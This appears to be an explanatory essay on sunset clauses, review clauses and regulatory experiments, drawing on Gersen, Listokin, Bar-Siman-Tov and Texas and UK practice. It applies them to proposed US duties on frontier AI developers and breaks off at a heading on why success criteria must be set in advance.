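# Sunset Clauses and Scheduled Review of Regulatory Experiments, with Application to Frontier AI

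## What sunset clauses, review clauses and regulatory experiments are

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have required companies that build the most advanced AI models to publish documents on how they manage those models' risks. The requirement would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress voted to renew it.

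The three-year limit is a sunset clause, a provision that ends a rule on a stated date unless lawmakers renew it. A review clause obliges somebody, usually a minister or an agency, to evaluate a rule by a stated date, whether or not the rule expires. A regulatory experiment is a rule that lawmakers adopt for a limited time to learn whether it works, with an evaluation planned from the start.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers act to keep it. A review clause requires an evaluation of the rule, which stays in force whatever the evaluator finds. A regulatory experiment normally includes a sunset clause to limit its duration and a review clause to provide for its evaluation. It also needs a question that lawmakers want the trial to answer.

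Legal writers use these terms differently. Flückiger (2024), in *Tracing the Evolutionary Path of Experimental Law*, defines sunset legislation as a temporary act whose extension depends on a thorough assessment of its effects. He reserves the term "experimental legislation", in the strict sense, for rules that lawmakers test under a scientific protocol they set in advance, and he notes that the most demanding scholars also require a control group. Many drafters write only an expiry date, so his definition of sunset legislation describes good practice better than actual practice.

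One such date appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–29* (2026), which Representative Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island offered in May 2026. It would have added one sentence to a bill, ending all of the bill's requirements five years after enactment. The sentence does not require anyone to collect evidence during the five years or report before they end, so the requirements could expire without any evaluation.

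A law can also be evaluated without ever expiring. In a 2016 agreement on better law-making, the three institutions that make EU law promised to consider review clauses systematically, and to use sunset clauses where a law should apply only for a fixed period, according to the European Parliament's summary. Since the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, British ministers have been able to put a review provision, an expiry date or both into the regulations they make.

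The June draft combined expiry with reporting. From January 2028 the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the US Commerce Department, would have reported to Congress every year on safety incidents, definitions that needed updating and gaps in the center's legal powers. The draft lacked a success criterion, meaning a measurable result, fixed before the rule takes effect, that the rule must reach to count as working. Members of Congress deciding on renewal in the third year would have had the reports but no agreed way of using them to judge the duty.

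### Similar devices

Governments often put end dates on emergency laws, which makes these laws easy to confuse with experiments. The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 had a two-year limit because the danger was expected to pass, not because Parliament wanted to use the two years to answer a question about the rules. A more recent example is the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors of the June draft moved its safety provisions into this bill in July 2026, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The bill would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final order after 90. The Secretary may renew a final order only on a fresh finding about the danger, not about whether such orders reduce danger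 in general.

The boundary is not always clear, though. Swiss lawmakers gave no formal mandate to evaluate their COVID emergency measures, but Flückiger derives an implicit duty to assess them from the Swiss constitution's articles on effectiveness, proportionality and arbitrary action. He also describes the drafting as trial and error, with officials correcting the text almost in real time. The officials learned from the rules, but the measures fall outside the definition of a regulatory experiment because that learning was not planned.

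A pilot project tries out a programme or a tool on a small scale, usually without changing anyone's legal duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists one: a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to create a standard template for documenting AI models. The obligation to run it falls on the institute, not on the developers. Some projects called pilots, however, are regulatory experiments. Since 2021 the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health has been able to authorise scientific "pilot trials" of the non-medical use of cannabis-type drugs, under strict conditions and on a legal basis that is valid for ten years. These trials lift a prohibition for the participants to find out what happens.

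In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises selected firms while they test new products, and relaxes some rules for them or advises them on how to comply. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up the first one in the mid-2010s for financial technology. Sandboxes have run for six to twelve months in the UK and for up to two years in France. Some relax no rules, such as one the French data protection authority has run for health care, which offers help with compliance but no exemption from EU data protection law. Flückiger counts sandboxes as the most recent form of experimental law, which is right for those where the regulator uses the results to decide whether a rule is necessary. Others test only whether a particular product is safe or lawful. Sandboxes also admit only a few firms that applied to join, while an experimental rule typically binds a whole region or class of people.

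A waiver frees a named firm, person or state from a rule that stays in force for everyone else. Most waivers exist to give relief, but a waiver becomes an experiment when the authority grants it for a limited time and on condition that someone evaluates the result. US federal officials have often handled states' requests to depart from national welfare rules this way.

Moratoria work in the opposite direction to most of these devices, because they stop something, such as an activity or rulemaking, for a set period. Alongside its sunset clause, the June draft contained a three-year moratorium on state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Both provisions would have ended on the same schedule, but the end of the moratorium would have returned powers to the states, while the sunset would have ended a duty on developers.

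Under a sunrise clause, a duty starts only once some condition is met, typically that the regulator is ready. For example, Section 5 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside assessor, but only from one year after the government has licensed the first assessor with capacity to take on work, or 90 days after a company first grows large enough to qualify, whichever comes later. If the government never licenses an assessor, the duty never starts. A late start can also shorten the time a duty operates before it expires. The June draft gave developers up to a year to publish their safety plans but counted the three years to expiry from enactment, so the duty might have operated for only two years.

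### Where the devices come from

From the sixteenth century, the English Parliament passed many laws that lasted only a few years or until the end of the next parliament. It extended the ones it still wanted through continuance acts, each of which renewed many expiring statutes at once. Some laws lapsed, including the act under which the Crown licensed printing, which the House of Commons declined to renew in 1695. Its expiry ended pre-publication censorship in England. Other laws remained temporary for generations. Parliament passed the Ballot Act 1872, which introduced the secret ballot, to run until the end of 1880, then extended it year by year into the twentieth century.

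The idea that a legislature might learn from a temporary law developed separately. Flückiger finds it in the work of Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, who in the 1820s advised lawmakers to apply a law on trial and observe its effects. In 1881 the Austrian jurist Julius Ofner spoke to lawyers in Vienna about how far legislatures should experiment. He cited the civil code that the Austrian government had introduced in Western Galicia, which it said it intended to extend to the whole of Austria if it proved successful. Eight years later the English jurist James Williams listed five marks of experimental legislation in the UK, including a restricted duration and a limited territory. Some nineteenth-century writers held that every new law is an experiment. That is true in the broad sense that nobody knows in advance exactly how a law will work, but it doesn't distinguish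 laws that someone plans to evaluate from laws that nobody will look at again.

The word "sunset" entered American lawmaking in 1976, when Colorado passed a law that would close state agencies on set dates unless the legislature voted to keep them. Florida and Alabama followed in the same year and Texas in 1977. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 36 states eventually passed broad sunset statutes, but only 22 still used the process by 1992. Most Texas agencies come up for abolition about every twelve years. Each agency writes a review of its own work, then a commission made up mostly of legislators conducts a separate review, holds hearings and recommends keeping, merging or closing the agency. Flückiger points out that sunset laws were meant to slow the growth of regulation, so they are not intended as experiments, even if they end up testing a rule for some years.

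Continental European countries took more interest in experiments than in expiry dates. From 1971, German federal law allowed the states to try replacing the usual two stages of legal training with a single course that combined university study and practical work. The French parliament legalised abortion in 1975 by suspending the criminal provision for five years, and made the change permanent in 1979. Since 2003 the French constitution has expressly allowed experimental provisions with a limited purpose and duration, and has let local authorities experiment with departures from national rules. By 2018, more than 50 Dutch statutes allowed regulators to adopt experimental rules.

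### Legal conditions for an experiment

An experiment with a law usually treats people unequally on purpose. For example, drivers may be allowed to go faster on one motorway than on another, or firms in one region may be exempt from a duty that binds firms elsewhere. Courts and scholars in France, Germany and the Netherlands long doubted that their constitutions permitted this, but they now generally accept it if a statute clearly authorises the experiment. The statute normally has to state the experiment's objective, duration and evaluation criteria, and the experiment must still respect proportionality, transparency and legal certainty. Under Dutch drafting guidelines, an experimental clause should state, among other things, its purpose, its duration and the rules from which regulators may depart.

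The Swiss government has a longer list of conditions, which Flückiger sets out:

- A departure from ordinary law needs a basis in a formal statute, with a narrow exception for small trials that benefit the people they affect.
- The government must be able to reverse the experiment.
- Trials with volunteers take priority, and participants should be able to return to the ordinary rules at short notice.
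- The act must state openly that it is experimental, and lawmakers may not use that label for a solution they already know to be final.
- The experiment must have a limited duration and cover a limited group or area.
- There must be a procedure for monitoring and evaluation, with criteria and resources for it.

The preference for volunteers makes an experiment fairer to the people in it but harder to learn from, because volunteers may differ from everyone else.

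The Swiss Federal Court considered the equality objection in 1982, in a case about a trial speed limit of 50 km/h in urban areas. It held that the government's power to set general speed limits includes the power to try one out in some places, and that a trial which helps prepare a well-founded permanent rule does not violate equal treatment. The court has gone further on proportionality, saying that when a measure's effects are uncertain, the authorities may in certain cases be obliged to try it under controlled risk.

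Any rule with an end date, experimental or not, is open to the objection that it conflicts with legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to know the law and plan by it. Fernandes da Silva Ranchordas (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, answers that the principle does not require lawmakers to leave legislation unchanged. Some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, and so for more certainty in the long run.

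### Two hard cases

The Ballot Act had a sunset clause because it would have ended if lawmakers had done nothing. Parliament renewed it every year, generally without debate, in a list with other expiring statutes, so members could approve the extension without discussing secret voting. Even powers that legislators routinely renew can lapse. In March 2020 the US House of Representatives left Washington without voting to extend several surveillance powers under the USA PATRIOT Act, and they lapsed. Yearly renewal of this kind is neither a review nor an experiment, because nobody has to gather evidence between renewals, and lawmakers may know no more about the law after thirty renewals than they did after the first.

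A law can instead be permanent but subject to a mandatory review every five years, which is common in the UK. Under the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015, ministers who regulate business must normally provide for a review of the regulations within five years and at least every five years after that, or state why a review would not be appropriate. Such a regulation has a review clause but no sunset clause. It is not a regulatory experiment, because lawmakers have not limited its duration.

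A permanent rule with a review clause differs from an experiment in what happens after a bad result. Opponents of the permanent rule must find the votes to repeal it, while under a sunset clause supporters must find the votes to keep the rule. This difference remains even if a careful five-year review, with measurements from before the rule took effect and criteria set in advance, could teach lawmakers more than a badly planned experiment. A statute could narrow the gap by requiring the minister to propose repeal if the rule misses its criteria. Such a rule would come very close to an experiment, but it would still remain in force until somebody acted.

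### Frontier models and the duties on their developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several US state laws and the federal bills set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, traces much of the federal draft to the frontier laws of California and New York and a similar one in Illinois.

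These laws and bills contain two kinds of duty. A documentation duty requires a developer to record and disclose facts about a model, such as its uses, tests, limits and incidents. The main example is the transparency report that a developer must publish when it releases a frontier model. An explanation duty requires a developer to explain why it judges a risk acceptable or how a model reaches its outputs. The June draft had a modest explanation duty. A large developer that significantly changed its frontier AI framework (its published plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks) would have had 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change.

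## Why make a rule temporary, and whether practice bears the argument out

The usual case for putting an end date on a new rule, such as a duty on AI developers to publish documents, is that nobody yet knows whether the rule will work. Lawmakers try it for a few years, look at the results and then decide. This reasoning depends on four premises:

1. Lawmakers know less about the rule's effects now than they will know when it expires.
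2. A review at the expiry date will collect that knowledge and draw conclusions from it.
3. The decision to renew, amend or drop the rule will follow those conclusions.
4. The end date does not itself spoil the rule while it is in force.

The American law professor Jacob Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, treats a temporary law as a decision made in stages. When the law expires, legislators have everything they knew when they passed it, plus whatever they have learned since. If they use what they have learned, they are at least as likely to choose well the second time. The benefit is greatest where the first decision had a high chance of being wrong. It also depends on there being a correct answer given the facts, because more data will not settle a disagreement about, for example, how much privacy to give up for security.

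Gersen adds that people tend to overestimate a danger that has just appeared, and that legislators may be unable to resist the demand for action. A temporary law lets them act and then reconsider once the fear has faded. His example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11 to back insurers against terrorism losses for three years. The reinsurance market had already recovered significantly by the time the act passed, so the law may have been unnecessary, but Congress had not made it permanent.

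The other benefit is that firms have more reason to be honest with legislators. Firms often know more than a committee does about what a rule will cost them, and they have reasons to mislead it. A lobbyist who misleads a committee about a permanent law may never have to face it on that subject again, but one who does so about a temporary law must come back and ask for something. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors fund a start-up in instalments and can stop at each one.

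The idea is old in American politics. In *Federalist* No. 26, Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. He argued that it would oblige Congress to debate the army regularly, and that the opposition would use each debate to warn the public. Gersen is not fully persuaded, because temporary laws may be easier to pass or may be debated less carefully at renewal. Bad policy could then last longer through repeated renewals than it would have as a single permanent act.

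### The argument in numbers

Suppose lawmakers are considering a rule that will turn out either well or badly. With probability 0.4 it yields a net benefit of 10 a year, and with probability 0.6 a net loss of 10 a year. They are looking ten years ahead and do not discount the future.

A permanent rule has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 a year, or −20 over the ten years. Passing no rule is worth 0, so lawmakers who could choose only once should reject the rule.

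A three-year trial has an expected value of −6 (three years at −2). Suppose reviewers can then tell without error whether the rule is good. A good rule runs for the remaining seven years and yields 70, which adds 28 to the expected value because the chance of a good rule is 0.4. A bad rule ends and adds nothing. The trial is therefore worth −6 + 28 = +22, so a rule that lawmakers should reject as a permanent measure is worth trying for three years.

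Real reviewers make mistakes. If they end 20% of good rules, the good rules contribute 0.4 × 0.8 × 70 = 22.4. If they also renew 30% of bad rules, the bad rules subtract 0.6 × 0.3 × 70 = 12.6. The trial is then worth only −6 + 22.4 − 12.6 = +3.8. If the review is no better than a coin toss, the trial is worth −13, and lawmakers would have done better not to run it.

| What lawmakers do | Expected value over ten years |
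|---|---|
| Pass no rule | 0 |
| Pass a permanent rule and never repeal it | −20 |
| Three-year trial, perfect review | +22 |
| Three-year trial, review ends 20% of good rules and renews 30% of bad ones | +3.8 |
| Three-year trial, coin-toss review | −13 |
| Three-year trial, always renewed | −20 |
| Three-year trial, always allowed to lapse | −6 |

If reviewers end a share *a* of good rules and renew a share *b* of bad ones, the trial is worth 22 − 28*a* − 42*b*. Renewing bad rules does more damage here because the rule is more likely to be bad than good. If reviewers make both mistakes at the same rate, they have to be right more than about 69% of the time for the trial to beat doing nothing.

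The result also depends on how unsure lawmakers were at the start. If the same rule has a 0.9 chance of being good, making it permanent is worth +80. A three-year trial is worth +87 with a perfect review, but only +72.3 with the 20% and 30% error rates. Lawmakers who are already fairly confident in a rule can lose by making it temporary, because the review will occasionally end a rule that works.

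A shorter trial is not always better, either. With a perfect review, each extra year of trial lowers the value by 6, since it prolongs a rule that is probably bad and delays nothing useful. But a five-year trial that allowed a perfect review would be worth +10, more than a three-year trial followed by the error-prone review.

The table assumes that nobody ever repeals the permanent rule, which overstates the trial's advantage. If lawmakers could be relied on to repeal a bad rule after three years, the permanent rule would also be worth +22. For it to match the trial with the error-prone review, lawmakers would have to repeal bad rules about 57% of the time and leave good ones alone. An end date therefore adds more value when repeal is harder.

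Yair Listokin (2008), in *Learning Through Policy Variation*, makes a similar calculation with discounting. An existing policy yields $50 a year for ever, worth $500 today at a discount rate of 10%. A new policy costs $20 to introduce and yields $120 a year with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.8, an average of $24 a year. Trying the new policy for a year and going back to the old one if it fails is worth about $586, because a failure lasts only one year while a success can continue indefinitely. The advantage disappears if the new policy costs $200 to introduce, or if it takes four years to tell whether it works, which lowers the expected value to about $495.

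Listokin concludes that when lawmakers can learn from a policy and reverse it, they should often prefer the riskier option. Sunset clauses make reversal easier, so he wants more of them. He suggests that one statute could schedule several policies in succession, so that if the legislature did nothing, the next policy would take effect instead of the current one continuing. But he thinks statutes are less suited to risky policies than agency rules or court decisions, because legislatures are slow to change statutes. He identifies sunk costs, the money people have spent on adapting and can't get back, as the main reason policies are hard to reverse. Where reversal is impossible, he recommends keeping the present policy and waiting for more information.

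### Whether lawmakers will know more later

The claim that knowledge grows with time is the least disputed of the four, and it is easiest to defend for new technologies. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022), a study for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body, names bioethics, genetics and artificial intelligence as fields where science moved so fast, and data were so scarce, that lawmakers could not settle on a lasting answer.

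Time alone doesn't always produce the knowledge lawmakers need, though. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 5% a year, and that a good rule halves it while a bad rule does nothing. The chance of three years without an accident is then about 86% under the bad rule and 93% under the good one. Lawmakers who initially thought the rule was 40% likely to be good should raise that to about 42% after three years without an accident. They have learned almost nothing about whether the rule prevents accidents, but they may have learned a good deal about compliance costs or whether firms followed the rule.

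Knowledge can also come from outside the trial. Gersen thinks temporary laws work best in this case, because the law applies while scientists study the problem, and nobody has to infer anything from how firms behave under it.

### Whether anyone collects the knowledge

An expiry date at least forces a subject onto the agenda. Gersen cites a study of US congressional committees that found expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of committee chairs in 1992. But setting a date doesn't establish what information legislators should have when they review the subject.

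The best numerical evidence on what legislatures do with temporary laws comes from Israel, where the legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov studied every law the Knesset had passed. *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018) tested the popular view that temporary laws serve evidence-based law-making and deliberate experiment. According to his summary of the results, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (2017), temporary laws rose from 3.49% of legislation in the first Knesset, elected in 1949, to 15.41% in the nineteenth, which sat from 2013 to 2015. Most of them had expired, but he still concluded that the findings undermine the supposed link with experiment and better law-making.

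In a Hebrew follow-up, *שעתן היפה של הוראות־השעה?* ("The finest hour of temporary provisions?"), Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) searched the Knesset's database of all Israeli laws up to June 2018 for titles containing the Hebrew phrase for "temporary provision". They found 23 such laws in the first decade and 172 in the most recent, unfinished one, more than in the first forty years combined. The method undercounts, because some laws that expire, such as a 1999 ban on human cloning, do not have the phrase in their titles. But it does not depend on a reader's judgement about what counts as temporary, so the trend is hard to dispute.

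The growth contradicts the view in legal scholar Sofia Ranchordas's 2014 book that temporary laws are rare and that practising lawyers hardly know them. It does not show that legislators were learning. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit find that the Knesset uses these laws not only for regulatory experiments but also for purposes such as stopgaps, moratoriums, emergency measures and arrangements for a single event. A law for a single event expires when the event is over, so a high rate of expiry is little evidence of evaluation. They also identify failings including laws with no mechanism for evaluation, repeated extensions, and legislators voting on extensions without proper information. *Sunset Legislation in Israel during the COVID-19 Pandemic* records a further dramatic increase during the pandemic, when urgency left even less room for planned evaluation.

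The Knesset also uses expiry dates to overcome opposition to a bill. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) argues that lawmakers should not make a law temporary merely to win agreement. Supporters of such a law have little reason to want a thorough review, because they accepted the expiry date to get the bill passed and hope to renew the law as quietly as possible.

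American states tried the opposite approach, writing a review procedure into general statutes. Gersen reports that enthusiasm for these laws faded quickly after the late 1970s. Agencies spent time and money preparing for review, legislative committees spent more conducting it, and both saw few or uncertain benefits. He quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who concluded in 1982 that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. Researchers in Tennessee found that the sunset law led legislators to review agencies more often, though more frequent review does not necessarily improve decisions.

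Texas is the main counterexample. Its Sunset Advisory Commission, which has its own staff, reviewed 26 agencies in its first round and recommended abolishing seven. By the commission's own count, Texas had abolished 95 agencies by 2023. It closed 42 completely and moved functions of the other 53 to existing or newly created agencies. That is an average of just over four abolitions per regular legislative session since 1979.

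In more than half of the abolitions, some of the agency's work continued elsewhere, and nobody can say how many of the 95 agencies Texas would have closed without a sunset process. The total also leaves out most of the commission's work, because the commission most often recommends keeping an agency and changing how it works. Texas does show that a legislature can carry out reviews for more than four decades if it gives somebody the staff, the timetable and the duty to publish recommendations. Calabresi made his judgement after only a few years' experience, too early to see this.

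Britain's ordinary five-year review of ministers' regulations creates less pressure to act, because a regulation usually stays in force if the department misses the deadline. Neither ministers nor the firms they regulate therefore have an urgent reason to press for the review. The House of Lords committee that examines such regulations has criticised departments for reviews that came late or never came. Australia links review to expiry. Under its Legislation Act 2003, rules made by ministers and agencies lapse after ten years unless the government has exempted or deferred them. Molloy and colleagues report that a review of this system, ten years after its enactment, found it effective overall and proposed some corrections.

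Reviews tend to be weakest for emergency laws. Molloy and colleagues examined counter-terrorism and COVID-19 laws in several countries and concluded that sunset clauses protect the public only if they are well drafted and lead to a substantive review. In the foreword to their study, Lord Norton, a British authority on Parliament, notes that few members may attend a debate on renewal and that debate time may be short. He also warns that a sunset clause may lead legislators to approve a bill too easily, because they expect to examine it properly later. In September 2020 the House of Commons had 90 minutes to debate whether to keep the temporary provisions of the Coronavirus Act, and voted 330 to 24 to keep them.

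The researchers chose these case studies because the clauses were prominent, so the studies cannot show how often reviews fail. Emergency powers are also an unusually hard test, because governments pass them in a hurry and few legislators want to be blamed for ending one too soon. Molloy and colleagues propose that the law specify the conditions of the review, for instance by requiring an independent reviewer to report to the legislature before it votes. This would work for ordinary rules too. If lawmakers also fixed success criteria in advance, it would be harder still for them to renew a rule without proper scrutiny.

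### Whether renewal follows the findings

Even a good review has no effect unless legislators act on it. The US targeted jobs tax credit paid employers to hire disadvantaged workers. Researchers built up extensive evidence that it had little or no influence on whom employers hired, but Congress extended it anyway. Gersen thinks Congress either ignored this evidence or gave more weight to politics.

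Gersen does not regard that as typical. Congress let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, and made a credit for low-income housing permanent. It has renewed some environmental statutes by changing only the date, but it rewrote much of the Superfund law on toxic waste sites when that law came up for renewal in 1986. From these cases Gersen concludes that renewal is neither automatic nor systematically tied to evidence. He had no comprehensive count, so he can warn against assuming either extreme but cannot estimate how often reviews matter.

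One explanation for the mixed record is that legislators vote on renewal by considering which older law would apply again if the temporary one lapsed, rather than whether the temporary one worked. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal this way. If the legislators with decisive votes can't accept the older law, they will renew the temporary one even after a poor evaluation, and if they prefer the older law, they may let the temporary one lapse despite an excellent evaluation. On this account, findings matter only when they change a legislator's view of the gap between the two laws.

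Lawmakers may vote on renewing a temporary law for reasons unrelated to its merits, as happened with Israel's citizenship law. The Knesset passed the law in 2003 as a temporary measure that prevented most Palestinians from the occupied territories who married Israelis from living with them in Israel, and extended it repeatedly for 18 years. In July 2021 the extension failed on a tied vote, after opposition parties that supported the policy voted against it to damage a new coalition government. The Knesset passed a new version the following March. Evidence about the law's effects had little to do with either vote. The repeated extensions also divided judges. According to Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, Supreme Court justices in 2006 treated the law's temporary nature as relevant to whether it was constitutional, but a justice suggested in 2012 that its temporary nature might instead be a sign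 of disproportion.

Legislators may also favour whatever is already in place. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) tested for this tendency in three survey experiments with Jewish Israelis in 2016. Respondents decided whether to approve a proposal to let the Israel Security Agency use physical means when interrogating Jewish Israeli terrorism suspects. In the first experiment, 1,206 people each saw one of 20 versions. The policy would last for anything from six months to permanently, and it was either new or had been in force for up to five years. Respondents were more willing to extend a policy already in force than to approve the same policy as a new one. They were also more willing to approve a temporary measure when it was presented as a compromise.

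The respondents learned nothing about whether the existing policy had worked, so evidence of success can't explain their preference for keeping it. They may have reasoned that a measure which had survived for years was probably tolerable, an understandable but weak inference. They were also members of the public judging a harsh security power, and legislators judging a reporting duty for companies might behave differently. Even so, the result suggests that lawmakers tend to make the worse of the two errors in the worked example, which is to renew a rule that should end.

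Expiry can also produce the opposite error. In 2009 the Texas legislature ran out of time and adjourned without passing the bills needed to continue several agencies, including the state's Department of Transportation, although nobody had judged the department a failure. The governor had to call a special session.

The Texas arrangement connects findings with votes more closely than most. The commission drafts a bill that continues the agency and includes the commission's recommended changes, so legislators who want the agency to survive have to vote on a text that reviewers wrote. This makes the recommendations convenient to adopt, but legislators can still amend the bill or reject the recommendations altogether. A legislature can hardly make the connection stronger because, as the tax law scholar Rebecca Kysar stresses in *Lasting Legislation* (2011), Congress enforces its own procedural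 rules and sidesteps them when political pressure is strong enough.

### What the end date does to the rule

A trial can mislead its reviewers because firms know it is a trial. Gersen distinguishes two cases. When a temporary law offers a benefit, firms may rush to collect it before it ends, so the response looks larger than it would under a permanent law. When a temporary law requires costly changes, firms that expect it to lapse may do as little as they can, so the response looks smaller. Legislators who trust those observations will extend benefits they should have ended and end requirements they should have kept.

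American wind power shows the rush before a deadline and the pause after it. Congress let a federal tax credit for wind energy lapse in 1999, 2001 and 2003, and each time new installed capacity fell by roughly three quarters or more the following year. Part of the fall occurred because developers had hurried to finish projects before the deadline. An estimate of the credit's effect based on a single year, before or after a lapse, would have been badly wrong.

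For a duty, the more important problem is that firms may wait it out. Suppose a firm can comply with a rule either by buying a system for 20 that lasts ten years or by doing the work by hand for 5 a year. Under a permanent rule the firm buys the system, since ten years of manual work would cost 50. Under a three-year trial it can do the work by hand for 15, then buy the system if lawmakers renew the rule. If the firm thinks the chance of renewal is *p*, waiting costs it 15 + 20*p* on average, so it will buy at once only if it thinks renewal is more than 25% likely.

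A sound rule can then fail its review only because firms expected it to fail. Reviewers see a rule that costs each firm 5 a year, when the permanent version would have cost 2 a year over ten years. They may also see poorer compliance, because firms have improvised.

A longer trial weakens this objection by giving firms more time to recover their outlay, and Gersen expects interested parties to treat a law with ten years to run much as they would a permanent one. Clear signals about renewal also help, because firms invest according to how long they expect the rule to last, not the date in the statute. The distortion is also smaller for rules that require little investment. A company that must write and publish a report each year can start and stop more cheaply than one that must rebuild a factory, although it may still put off hiring permanent staff for the work.

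Reviewers who know about the distortion can also allow for it. They can ask firms how they complied and what they would have done under a permanent rule, and treat costs in the first year or two as start-up costs. This makes the review harder, and the firms answering have an interest in the outcome. Some will overstate the cost of compliance, and others may comply unusually well during the trial, hoping lawmakers will see no need for anything stricter.

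Ranchordas argues that temporary rules are permissible despite the objection that they create legal uncertainty, but this argument does not help a firm decide whether to buy the system.

### Lobbying at each renewal

Kysar makes the broadest case against temporary laws. She argues that they disrupt planning by government and business, entrench the preferences of today's majority, and let legislators extract more from interest groups. A firm that benefits from an expiring provision has to return to Congress every time it runs out, which gives legislators another chance to ask for political support.

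Her main evidence is tax law. Congressional staff listed 18 tax provisions due to expire in 1990 and 69 due to expire in 2010. Congress has also been slow to decide whether to keep such provisions. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, counted 16 extensions of the temporary research tax credit in 33 years, and eight extensions since 1996 of a credit for hiring disadvantaged workers. Congress made the research credit permanent in December 2015.

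Most of these dates had nothing to do with experiment. Official estimates count the cost of a tax cut over a fixed number of years, called the budget window, so a cut that expires early looks cheaper and is less likely to breach the rules on offsetting its cost. George Yin (2009), in *Temporary-Effect Legislation, Political Accountability, and Fiscal Restraint*, defends temporary laws on budgetary grounds. He argues that every extension has to be estimated again, so the process eventually counts the whole cost, apart from errors of estimation. Kysar replies that Congress moves the baseline from which it measures costs and makes exceptions to its own offset rules. Both arguments concern honest budgeting, and neither does much to show whether lawmakers learn anything from a trial.

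Gersen doubts that expiring laws lead to more lobbying overall, because a firm should pay less for a shorter benefit. Suppose a provision is worth *v* a year to a firm that values next year's money at 90% of this year's. A permanent provision is worth 10*v* today, and a three-year provision 2.71*v*. If the firm were certain of renewal, it might offer up to 2.71*v* every three years, but the present value of all those payments is also 10*v*, so splitting the deal into instalments does not raise the total the firm is willing to pay. The firm does have to pay to organise each time, however, and the lower price may attract smaller groups that could not have afforded to lobby for a permanent law. Gersen admits that the net effect is speculative.

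In *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, Fagan and Faure (2011) reply that Kysar is persuasive about tax but extends her argument too far beyond it. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Kysar herself recommends a weaker presumption against temporary laws in emergencies and for experiments. Her evidence comes from benefits that firms wanted to keep and that Congress never seriously intended to evaluate. It applies to a regulatory experiment only to the extent that the experiment is also renewed repeatedly without new findings.

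Duties raise a different lobbying problem that the tax cases don't show. The firms that bear the cost of a duty want it to lapse, and they need only prevent a vote. The people it protects are usually more numerous, less organised and less aware of when it expires. For example, Congress passed the federal ban on certain assault weapons in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and the ban lapsed in 2004 after lobbying by the National Rifle Association in an election year, despite proposals to make it permanent. When a duty guards against a severe harm, as the frontier AI duties do, such a lapse also leaves a gap in protection.

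Listokin proposes discouraging such stalling with what he calls a penalty sunset. The statute provides that something unpleasant, rather than the earlier law, will take effect on the expiry date, which gives legislators a strong reason to act. If the fallback were stricter than the rule on trial, firms would have to ask for a decision and could no longer gain by delaying one. The device makes the trial less informative, because firms that want to avoid the fallback will try harder than they would under a permanent rule. It also can't guarantee a sensible decision. Listokin claims only that legislators who have to act are likely to pay attention to what the trial has shown.

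## Success criteria set in advance

A review can guide a vote on renewal only if people agree on what counts as a good result. If lawmakers don't settle this before a trial starts, they will have to settle it afterwards, when each side already knows which criteria favor its position.

Suppose a city council makes restaurants display their hygiene grades at the door for three years, as an experiment. To judge the rule at the end, the council needs five things:

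- The objective is the change the council wants to bring about: fewer people falling ill from restaurant food.
- The indicator is something officials can measure that should move with the objective, such as the share of restaurants that pass an unannounced inspection.
- The baseline is the indicator's value before the rule takes effect, say 60%.
- The threshold is the improvement that counts as success, say 10 percentage points.
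- The decision rule states what follows from each possible result: renew the rule, amend it, end it or extend the test.

Lawmakers often write down only an objective, such as "to reduce illness", which one fewer case a year would satisfy. An indicator without a threshold isn't much better. If the pass rate rises from 60% to 66%, supporters can reasonably call it progress and opponents a disappointment.

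An indicator can also improve while the objective does not. Restaurants might pass more inspections because owners have learned what inspectors look for, while just as many customers fall ill. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends in *Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2014) that agencies define objectives by outcomes, such as illness, where they can, rather than by outputs, such as inspections. *Retrospective Review*, from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, includes a checklist question on whether reviewers will be able to measure both, so that they can see whether the outputs lead to the outcomes.

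The baseline is the hardest part to add later, because nobody can go back and inspect last year's kitchens. Cost data are also hard to recover afterward. *Learning from Experience* (Aldy, 2014) describes how economists at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to find out what five major rules had actually cost. Public data were insufficient for four of the five, so the economists had to ask industry compliance experts.

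### Why the order matters

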